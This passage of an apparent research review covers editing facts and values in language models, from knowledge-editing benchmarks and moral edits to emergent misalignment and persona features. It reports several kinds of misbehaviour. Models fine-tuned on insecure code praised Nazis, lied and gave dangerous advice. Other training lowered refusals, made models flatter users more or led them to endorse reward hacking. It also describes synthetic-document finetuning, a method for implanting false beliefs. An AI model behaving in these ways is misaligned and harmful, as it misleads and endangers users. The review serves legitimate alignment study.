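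On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7%. It abandoned 3.7% of the edits, which lowered its success rate on the edited facts to 96.2%, about three points below AlphaEdit's. Removing the second term reduced relation specificity by 16.3 points but logical generalization by only 1.3. Removing the third term reduced logical generalization by 10.9 points and relation specificity by 4.1. The two failures therefore have partly different remedies, even though the same change to the weights causes both.

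Before changing the weights, JNO derives an edit's consequences with logical rules and a language model, then writes them in alongside the edit. An audit found no errors in about 90% of the resulting lists. The other methods in the comparison received the same lists, so better planning explains JNO's lead, but all the methods had help that an editor with a single triple would lack.

### Revising beliefs in the prompt

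In-context editing leaves the model to work out the consequences of a new statement, which models have often done badly too. *Belief Revision* introduced a test called Belief-R in 2024 and found that about 30 models generally struggled to revise their conclusions when new premises required it.

*AGM-Bench* uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios to test whether seven models follow the AGM postulates when they revise beliefs in the prompt. The models usually accepted the new belief and kept their beliefs consistent, as success and consistency require. But they systematically violated inclusion and another postulate, preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to survive. Over a series of revisions, they kept beliefs that the prompt had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at single revisions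 but got worse faster over several.

Nobody changed the weights, so these failures can't come from a faulty weight-editing method, and they don't show how well weight edits work. Both named reasoning models date from early 2025, and current models may do better.

### Training on documents about a false fact

A model can also use a new fact from a prompt without giving up the old one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompting and AlphaEdit with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. One of their 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has three steps:

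1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences.
2. A language model turns this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, using low-rank adapters.

Slocum and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model and the model trained on documents both used the false temperature. The model edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, although the researchers had converted every clause of the description into a separate edit.

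False beliefs held up better under pressure when they came from training on documents than when they came from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. The prompted model often returned to the truth, while the one trained on documents usually kept the false belief. It also defended the belief through four rounds of debate with another model.

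The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues made the 40,000 documents more varied without adding any, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the claim influenced answers to indirect questions much more. This may be why an edit based on one sentence misses so many ripple effects. The number of trained parameters mattered less. Even rank-one adapters, the smallest possible, implanted beliefs strongly if the model trained on the documents ten times instead of once.

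Implausible claims were harder to implant. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training predicted well whether training would implant it. Strongly held beliefs were therefore harder to replace, much as deeply entrenched beliefs should be given up last in AGM belief revision.

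There is less evidence on side effects, because Slocum and colleagues designed their main tests to measure how deep a belief goes rather than what else the training changes. They did find that when the training data lacked ordinary web pages and a tag marking the synthetic documents, the model mentioned the implanted claim too often in answers to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues left values for later work, and others have since tried the method on values. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several projects that mix synthetic documents into earlier stages of training to instil values. One of these, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), trained models on documents about their specification, a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Two models with different specifications could then adopt different values from identical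 further training.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had less success when the documents had to overturn something the model had already learned. Their documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it. The documents should have prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents add new associations predictably but have unpredictable effects when they must override old ones.

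### What factual edits offer as a benchmark for values

Factual edits can serve as a control for value edits, though they aren't precise enough to be a standard. An experimenter who edits a model's judgement of white lies could also edit a fact in the same model with the same method, then compare the damage. In GPT-J, ROME corrupted about 66% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. If a moral edit disturbed a similar share of nearby moral judgements, the method would be enough to explain the damage. There would be reason to suspect that the model's values are unusually entangled only if the moral edit spread much further.

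A fair comparison would match a moral edit with edits to well-known facts. Lying comes up in far more texts than an obscure person's birthplace, and ROME did about ten times worse on logical generalization for popular subjects than for random ones.

The before-and-after comparison that Liu and colleagues propose applies directly to moral questions too. Measuring how effects vary with distance from the target can also be informative. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the resulting shifts were weaker on questions further from the training topics, though they still affected other tasks. But neither measurement can distinguish a ripple effect from a side effect.

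To score how an edit affects a model's other answers, an experimenter needs to know what those answers should be. RippleEdits derives them from rules about families and places, and the Bayesian testbed calculates them from a corpus its designers wrote. For the white-lie edit, the experimenter would have to list in advance which other verdicts should change. Two experimenters who permit white lies for different reasons would write different lists and could give the same edited model opposite scores.

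## Do edited values stay local?

The direct evidence on edited values comes from a handful of experiments that edit quite different things. Some change a model's verdict on a single act, while others use thousands of examples to make a model express a broad value such as honesty. Unlike RippleEdits, none of them specifies in advance which other answers should change, so readers have to judge whether each spillover follows from the edit.

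### Verdicts on single acts

The most direct test is CounterMoral, a benchmark by Ripa and Davies. They had GPT-4 write 30 broad actions for each of four ethical frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics, which stresses caring relationships and the needs of the people in them. GPT-4 then wrote about ten specific versions of each action, such as "keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances" for "keeping promises". Each action has a likely and an unlikely judgement, and the benchmark contains more than 1,200 edits. The paper appeared in 2026, but the experiments date from 2024 and mostly use GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019.

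The table gives average percentage scores for the specific actions. SERAC stores edits separately and sends a question to a second model if a classifier labels the question as covered by an edit. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

| Method | Edited prompt | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 18 | 16 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 100 | 93 | 86 |
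| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| SERAC | 100 | 73 | 75 |
| IKE | 100 | 57 | 81 |

ROME nearly always changed the edited judgement, but the change rarely carried over when the act was described in different words. An edit to "Stealing from a store is seen as" would usually carry over to "Stealing from a store is regarded as", but not to "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as", because different words for the act give ROME a different key. Shoplifting is stealing from a store, so this is a missed ripple effect, not a sign of precision. ROME did somewhat better on the larger Llama 2 7B, scoring 47% on reworded broad actions, compared with 30% on GPT-2 XL.

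Because LoRA came out ahead, Ripa and Davies suspect that models spread moral reasoning over more of their parameters than they do facts. The experiment can't test this because it includes no factual edits. ROME would probably also do badly on a fact if the question described the subject instead of naming it.

### A locality test that every method passed

Each edit in CounterMoral comes with ten neighbouring prompts about other acts that should still receive the old judgement. One edit replaces "criminal activity" with "social rebellion" as the judgement of stealing from a store, and its neighbours include embezzling funds, evading taxes and smuggling goods. Ripa and Davies first counted how often the model's output on such prompts was the same before and after the edit. Every method got a perfect score, probably because this measure detects only changes in output, and an edit can shift probabilities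 without changing the output.

They then switched to the average change in a judgement's probability,

$$\lvert P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\rvert$$

where $x$ is a neighbouring prompt and $y$ the judgement. The averages ranged from 0 for SERAC to 0.0027 for IKE.

These small numbers may reflect low starting probabilities rather than almost perfect locality. An edit that completely eliminates a judgement with a probability of 0.001 lowers that probability by only 0.001. The results fit this explanation. For care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL gave the old and new judgements nearly equal probabilities before the edit, which suggests that both were very low, and the measured spillover was close to zero. Four of the five methods had their largest spillover for utilitarianism, where the old judgement was clearly more probable. A ratio of probabilities would have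 been more informative than a difference.

The choice of neighbours is another weakness. Someone who comes to see shoplifting as social rebellion might reasonably see illegal downloading the same way, but the test would count that as damage. The neighbours are also all different acts with different keys, which ROME should be least likely to disturb. When ROME edited facts, most of the damage was to other facts about the same subject. CounterMoral has no equivalent questions about the edited act, such as whether stealing from a store still harms the owner or can still lead to an arrest.

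### Other opinions of the same person

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, did test the same subject. Their edits change a model's answers about public figures' opinions, so the topics are political and moral but the edits are to facts. The benchmark contains 2,178 recorded stances of 261 people, and each edit reverses one stance. For instance, one edit changes Kamala Harris's stance to opposing higher taxes on the wealthy.

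GPT-4.1 scored each answer 0 if it didn't state the right opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without consistent evidence, and 2 if it added evidence that fitted. For the edited question, the right opinion is the new one. For the other two columns, it is the person's real opinion. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Edited opinion | Same person, other issues | Other people, same issue |
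|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 | 0.29 | 1.46 |

An answer that states the real opinion scores at least 1, so an average of 0.08 means the model stated it in at most 8% of cases. ROME did far more damage to the same person's other opinions than to other people's opinions on the same issue, as one would expect of a method that indexes its edits by subject. LoRA, which generalized best in CounterMoral, damaged both almost completely. A method that makes a model give the new answer to too many questions will also score well on rewordings, so high generalization is reassuring only alongside a good test of locality.

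Some of these changes could be ripple effects. A Bayesian reasoner who learned that Harris opposed higher taxes on the wealthy would also think she was more likely to hold other conservative views. But one surprising opinion can't justify losing nearly all the others, and it has no bearing on what John Kerry thinks about taxes, so most of the damage must be side effects.

The edits also failed to change related answers that should have changed. After one ROME edit, a Mistral model stated that Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited a bill she had supposedly co-written to ban assault weapons. To address this, Cao and colleagues asked the edited model for supporting evidence, which it invented, and then edited again with the opinion and the evidence together. This made the answers more consistent and reduced the side effects (last row of the table).

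### Moral shifts after a single edit

Huang and colleagues looked for effects much further from the target. They edited one behaviour or judgement, then tested the model on other scenarios from BehaviorBench, a collection of 1,001 scenarios in ten datasets. Some test everyday norms, some have a clear right answer and some are dilemmas. In one of the clear cases, a student discussing a group project can credit the other members or exaggerate their own part.

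A single edit changed moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels, across many of these scenarios. Harmful edits could lower it broadly, and benevolent ones could raise it. ROME and fine-tuning generally shifted it more than instructions in the prompt did. Accuracy changed most on scenarios about justice and virtue, less on everyday morality, and least on deontology. The 20 proprietary models could be edited only through prompts. Among them, models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 and o3, were less affected by harmful edits than their predecessors.

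Huang and colleagues use a strict definition of locality, under which each of these wider shifts is a failure, but they present the shifts as a second use of editing, with obvious dangers. A changed answer lowers moral accuracy by the same amount whether or not there was a reason for the change. Suppose an edit makes the model exaggerate its part in the group project. If it also starts to approve of padding a CV, the edit may have weakened its commitment to honesty, and the new verdict follows from that. If it starts to approve of assault, the change is a side effect.

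The labels are debatable too. In one dilemma, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's life, and the benchmark labels refusal as the good action. An edit that made a model give more weight to suffering might reasonably change its answer.

Moral answers can also shift after edits that have nothing to do with morality. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME to make ten factual edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. They then compared the original and edited models as follows:

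1. Both models wrote free-form answers to the same prompts, which the researchers grouped by topic.
2. For each group, a language model read a sample of the answers and proposed a description of how the two models differed.
3. Another language model used this description to guess which model had written answers it had not seen before.
4. The researchers kept the description only if the guesses were better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions they had tested.

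On prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 of the 135 descriptions passed. One recurring theme was that the edited model more often endorsed dominance and maximising utility, and more readily justified harm or deception. It also shifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test that compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on similar questions showed almost no change.

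The capital of Albania has no bearing on deception, so the ethical drift is plainly a side effect. Its strength is less certain. A description often combines several differences, and the guesses might have succeeded because of the part about Albanian politics rather than the part about ethics. The test also covers only the individual descriptions, not the themes that a language model later drew from them. However, the test doesn't find differences everywhere. When Pope and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions passed.

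Together, the two studies suggest that some of the moral shift after a moral edit could be general damage from the editing method. To measure how much, BehaviorBench would need a comparison group of models with only factual edits.

### Values that rise together

Inducing a broad value takes more than one sentence of training data. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) induced 15 values, including honesty, creativity, justice and deception, in eight open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They had a language model list the values expressed by each answer in existing pairs of answers. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and used DPO to train the eight models to prefer that answer, even if the original raters had preferred the other.

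They then gave the models 6,360 writing requests on 212 political issues and measured how often the target value appeared. In the five models that had already been trained further after pre-training, it appeared in about 3% of answers before the new training and about 4% after. Prompting the model to express the value raised this to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. Combining the prompt with the new training raised it to between 22% and 56%. So in these models, nearly all of the effect came from the prompt. The new training made much difference by itself only in the three models with pre-training alone, where it raised the rate from under 2% to between 5% and 11%.

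The spillover results reflect the combination of prompt and training. For post-trained models, they mostly describe what happens when a model is prompted to display a value, which is a weaker edit than a lasting change to its weights.

Models with induced justice also expressed fairness and equality, those with induced creativity also expressed innovation, and those with induced honesty also expressed transparency and respect. Fairness is arguably a ripple effect of justice, because it is hard to treat people justly without treating them fairly. Innovation is almost another word for creativity. Honesty less clearly implies respect, since an honest remark can be disrespectful.

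But respect was among the five most frequent values for most of the targets, even for violence in the post-trained models. The lists rank values by their frequency after the induction, not by how much they rose, so respect may just be common in writing about politics. The training data could also explain some of the pairings. If answers that express justice usually express fairness too, DPO rewarded both, and the models could have learned them together without an internal link between the two values.

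Inducing deception barely worked in the post-trained models, whose most frequent values afterward were transparency and accountability. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier safety training. In belief-revision terms, honesty seems to have been too entrenched for this edit to displace.

### Refusals and validating language

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. Inducing empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made the models refuse more often. Inducing violence or deception made them refuse less often, and inducing creativity lowered refusals more than either.

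More refusals are a plausible ripple effect of legality, since a model that values legality should not help people break the law. Valuing creativity is no reason to help with crime, so the fall in refusals is a side effect. These results don't show that creativity is more dangerous than violence, because they partly reflect how far the models adopted each value. At the main training setting, creativity appeared in 22% of answers on political issues, deception in 9% and violence in only 3%.

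A further test covered 14 ways chatbots present themselves as human, such as claiming a childhood or a body. On average across the models, inducing any of the 15 values increased empathetic language and validation of users. An editor would expect this when inducing empathy, but it is a side effect when inducing honesty. It becomes a problem if the validation turns into flattery, because an honest adviser sometimes has to tell people they are wrong. The measure may overstate how sycophantic the models became, though, because a model can validate someone's feelings without agreeing with a false claim.

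Since every value had this effect, the cause is probably something all the inductions shared, perhaps the preference data or the style of the prompts. Training a control model on random pairs from the same data could have tested this, but the models with induced values were compared only with the original models.

### Training the other values to stay the same

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used a better control and got much cleaner results. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include self-direction, security, achievement and conformity. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters rated 594 statements on a scale from 1 to 6, including one about the importance of questioning information for oneself. For each target value, the researchers changed the ratings of its statements to 1, left the model's other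 ratings unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter on the full set. The control adapter was trained the same way on the model's original ratings.

On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while those for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. When the target was self-direction in Qwen3 8B, its ratings fell by 2.96 points and those for other values moved by 0.28. The edit to security in Llama 3.1 8B was the least local, with ratings for security falling by 3.07 points and those for other values moving by 0.89. Ratings for hedonism hardly fell in any of the models.

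These are the best locality figures for any broad value, but the model was in effect trained to produce them, because the training data included examples that kept nine tenths of the values unchanged. The experiment shows that a model can change its ratings of one value separately when it has examples of what to preserve, but not that the values were independent beforehand or that the others would stay the same without those examples.

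Preserving all the other ratings may even be the wrong goal. In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict. We might expect someone who stops caring about conformity to care more about self-direction, and training that keeps the self-direction rating fixed would suppress this ripple effect. The method also can't keep every comparison between values the same, just as Ji couldn't with promises and pledges.

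### From survey answers to behaviour

A model could learn to rate security as unimportant and still give the same advice as before. To test whether an edit changes advice, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. People who value security should tend to side with the writer, and those who care little about it should do so less often.

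The researchers measured how far the probabilities of three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral) moved in the expected direction:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(p_i^{\text{edited}} - p_i^{\text{control}}\big)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the verdict that fits a low regard for the value, −1 for the verdict that fits a high regard and 0.5 for the remaining one. A complete switch from the high-regard verdict to the low-regard one would therefore score 200%. Across seven values, the average gain was 18.5% for Qwen3 8B, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. The survey answers carried over to the verdicts, but weakly in two of the three models. DPO and steering, using data from the same statements, had almost no effect or moved the verdicts slightly in the wrong direction.

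Conformity was the exception. Its ratings fell by about two to three points, but verdicts on the posts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about restraint, such as following an organisation's protocols. When they rewrote these as active choices and retrained the models, the gain became positive in every model. Rewriting the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism in terms of restraint made the transfer worse. For universalism in Qwen3 8B, the gain fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

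If the training had changed a value the models apply everywhere, the wording of the statements should have mattered much less. The models seem to have learned something closer to an attitude towards a certain kind of sentence, which affects their advice only when the advice resembles those sentences. ROME had the same weakness with shoplifting, on a smaller scale.

The results from a text-based game are easier to interpret. Models edited to value achievement less scored fewer points and broke fewer ethical rules. If they had been breaking rules to win, the drop in violations is a ripple effect, because valuing achievement less gave them less reason to break rules. Lowering the value they placed on power had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B sought more power in the game and committed more violations.

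The Reddit test for each value used only posts about that value, so it measures whether an edit changes the model's behaviour but not whether the change is limited to that value. Advice about loyalty or fairness might have changed even though the survey ratings for those values did not.

### General abilities after an edit

All four studies that tested general knowledge or reasoning found little damage. Huang and colleagues' edits to Llama 3 8B changed scores on four tests by little more than a point. Arora and colleagues found almost no change in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the survey experiment, average scores on the same two tests fell by at most about two points.

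These results show that the edits didn't break the models, but they are poor evidence that moral edits stay local. After ROME opinion edits with evidence, for example, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 84% of mathematics problems, the same share as before, although it had lost most of its information about the edited person's other opinions. A test can also be too easy to reveal damage. Huang and colleagues report 99.6% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B before any edit, while Nie and colleagues measured 77.8% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so the test behind the higher score may have been unusually lenient.

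### Matching a moral edit with a factual one

None of these experiments edits both facts and values in the same model, with the same method and to the same degree, so they cannot show whether values are harder to edit locally than facts. CounterMoral comes closest because it copies the format of a factual benchmark, CounterFact, but Ripa and Davies compare the two benchmarks only by phrase length.

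One obstacle is that two edits can both succeed completely and still differ in strength. A simple measure of strength is how far an edit moves the odds of the new answer $o^*$ against the old answer $o$:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*)}{P_{\text{after}}(o)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{P_{\text{before}}(o)}$$

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Rome 0.001, and an edit swaps them. The natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities changes by about 13.6. Now suppose "accountability" and "self-incrimination" both start at 0.01, and an edit raises the second to 0.9 while the first stays the same. The log ratio changes by about 4.5, a third as much, but both edits score 100% for reliability. If the moral edit caused less spillover, that might only be because it was a smaller change.

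Another obstacle is choosing test questions that are equally close to the two targets. Gradient similarity predicts how far factual edits carry over, but if a model's values are unusually entangled, their gradients should also be unusually similar, and matching the questions on gradients would hide the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Human ratings of how closely two questions are related would avoid this problem.

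Comparing edits to single moral verdicts with edits to facts takes little more than running CounterMoral and CounterFact on the same current model. Training a broad value such as honesty on tens of thousands of pairs of answers is too different from a one-sentence factual edit to compare the two directly. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted with 40,000 documents are closer in scale. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents about a false baking temperature and another on the same number of documents about the value of white lies, then compare how far each change spreads.

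## Why training on one narrow behaviour can change many others

The experiments on editing values explicitly targeted a verdict, such as one on stealing, or a value like honesty. Training a model on examples of how to act can also change its dispositions, even when the examples don't mention values, and this has produced the widest unintended changes so far. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

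### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

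According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

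Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same flawed code as before, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

The second control used the same flawed code but changed the apparent intention behind it, so the code alone can't explain the spread. An assistant that hides a flaw in code for an unsuspecting user seems malicious, whereas one that gives a teacher a flawed example is being helpful. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model became broadly misaligned only when the examples were hard to explain without malice.

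This makes the spread hard to classify. For a developer who wanted only insecure code, praise of Nazis is plainly a side effect. But if the examples are evidence that the assistant is malicious, we would expect it to give harmful advice on other subjects too. Similarly, the diner with a weak stomach reversed three preferences because one underlying reason had changed.

Later work weakens the control somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version with legitimate requests and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate requests reached only 0.3%.

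Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the intention behind insecure code affects the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, a step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with a legitimate request. However, the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and a step on ordinary chat pushed slightly harder than either. After full training, the model's free-form answers were misaligned no more often with insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%) than with the legitimate version (4.5% to 8.0%).

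The training behaviour doesn't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced some misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

### How widely the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than on secure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

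| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect, but GPT-4o did. Its misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the same test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in alignment.

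Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Turner and colleagues trained the models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which resembles the test questions more closely than code does. The size threshold in the table may therefore apply only to code.

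Other replications found that small details of the data matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length explained most of the apparent power of a few good examples to undo misalignment almost at once. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Researchers have now shown that narrow training can cause broad misalignment in four major open-weight families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) extends the tests to recent models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

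### Narrow solutions are possible but harder to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its examples by giving bad advice about medicine only, or about everything. The examples contain no questions on other subjects, so they don't favour either solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow solution if training also penalises changes elsewhere:

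$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ measures how badly the model fits the examples. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the examples well, and stable if it still fits them after small random disturbances to the weights. The general solution was better on both measures. According to the account of this work by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the narrow solution is so fragile that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment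 to spread.

A small calculation shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights. Each unit of $a$ makes its advice worse by 3 points on every subject, and each unit of $b$ makes it worse by 1 point on medical questions only. To fit the medical examples, the advice must get worse by 10 points:

$$3a + b = 10$$

The smallest change that achieves this is the general solution, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, which has size $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$. It also makes advice on every other subject 9 points worse. The narrow solution, $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, has size 10. It is less stable, because random noise proportional to the size of the change would disturb it about three times as much. Training in small steps from zero leads to the general solution, since every step changes $a$ three times as much as $b$.

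In this example, the smallest change to the weights causes a broad change in behaviour. Limiting the size of an edit, as many editing methods do, can therefore favour the edit with the broadest effect on behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether ordinary training would sometimes find a narrow solution by itself. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell. No run produced a model that fitted the data as well as the others did but was clearly better aligned on other subjects.

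Stopping training early may limit the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps in one run, before its alignment score differed significantly from the control's. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the task. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and Nadaf detected a push towards misalignment at the first step, so some of the spread may begin early and become visible only later.

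The side effects of keeping a change narrow depend on which data the restriction applies to. Kaczér and colleagues tried penalising the model according to how far its answers moved on the training data, instead of on other subjects. This prevented emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and it interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required unusual answers.

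Mixing in ordinary examples worked better overall. For each candidate example $d$, Kaczér and colleagues compared how poorly misaligned models and the original model predicted the answer:

$$s_d = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find a good answer much less likely than the original model does, so training on it opposes the unwanted change. After removing refusals, which had made answers less coherent, they found that this method allowed the narrow behaviour and prevented most of the spread. Nie and colleagues had kept survey ratings of other values stable in much the same way, by including examples of what should not change.

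### Character traits as directions in a model's activations

A general solution would be easy to learn if the model already represented the kind of character who gives bad advice. According to this persona account, pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, as the simulator view suggests. Fine-tuning then only has to make a bad character more active, which fits the examples but also brings out the character's other habits.

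Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed one way to find such characters in *Persona Vectors*. A model answers the same questions with one prompt that asks for a trait, such as evil, and another that asks for its opposite. The researchers keep answers that a second model judges to show the intended trait, then average the activations over the words of each answer. The trait direction in layer $l$ is the difference between the two averages:

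$$e^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+^l(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-^l(q_i)$$

Here $h_+^l(q_i)$ and $h_-^l(q_i)$ are the activations for question $q_i$ with and without the trait. Developers can monitor how active this direction is or use it to steer the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that these directions emerge early in pre-training, and that early versions can often still steer the finished model. This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses directions that already exist in the model.

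Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for characters without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. Their search had four steps:

1. They recorded the features' activity on 44 questions before and after training on incorrect advice.
2. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased and kept 1,000 candidates.
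3. They strengthened each candidate in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether this reduced it.
4. They read the texts that activated the strongest features to work out what each represented.

The most important feature was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features represented sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

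In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced it almost to its original level. The web documents most closely linked to these features contained stories about villains and domination.

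Steering can make a model's answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues allowed this in up to 10% of answers when they chose how strongly to steer. Different features also affect different kinds of misconduct. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. Suppressing one feature may therefore leave other problems in place.

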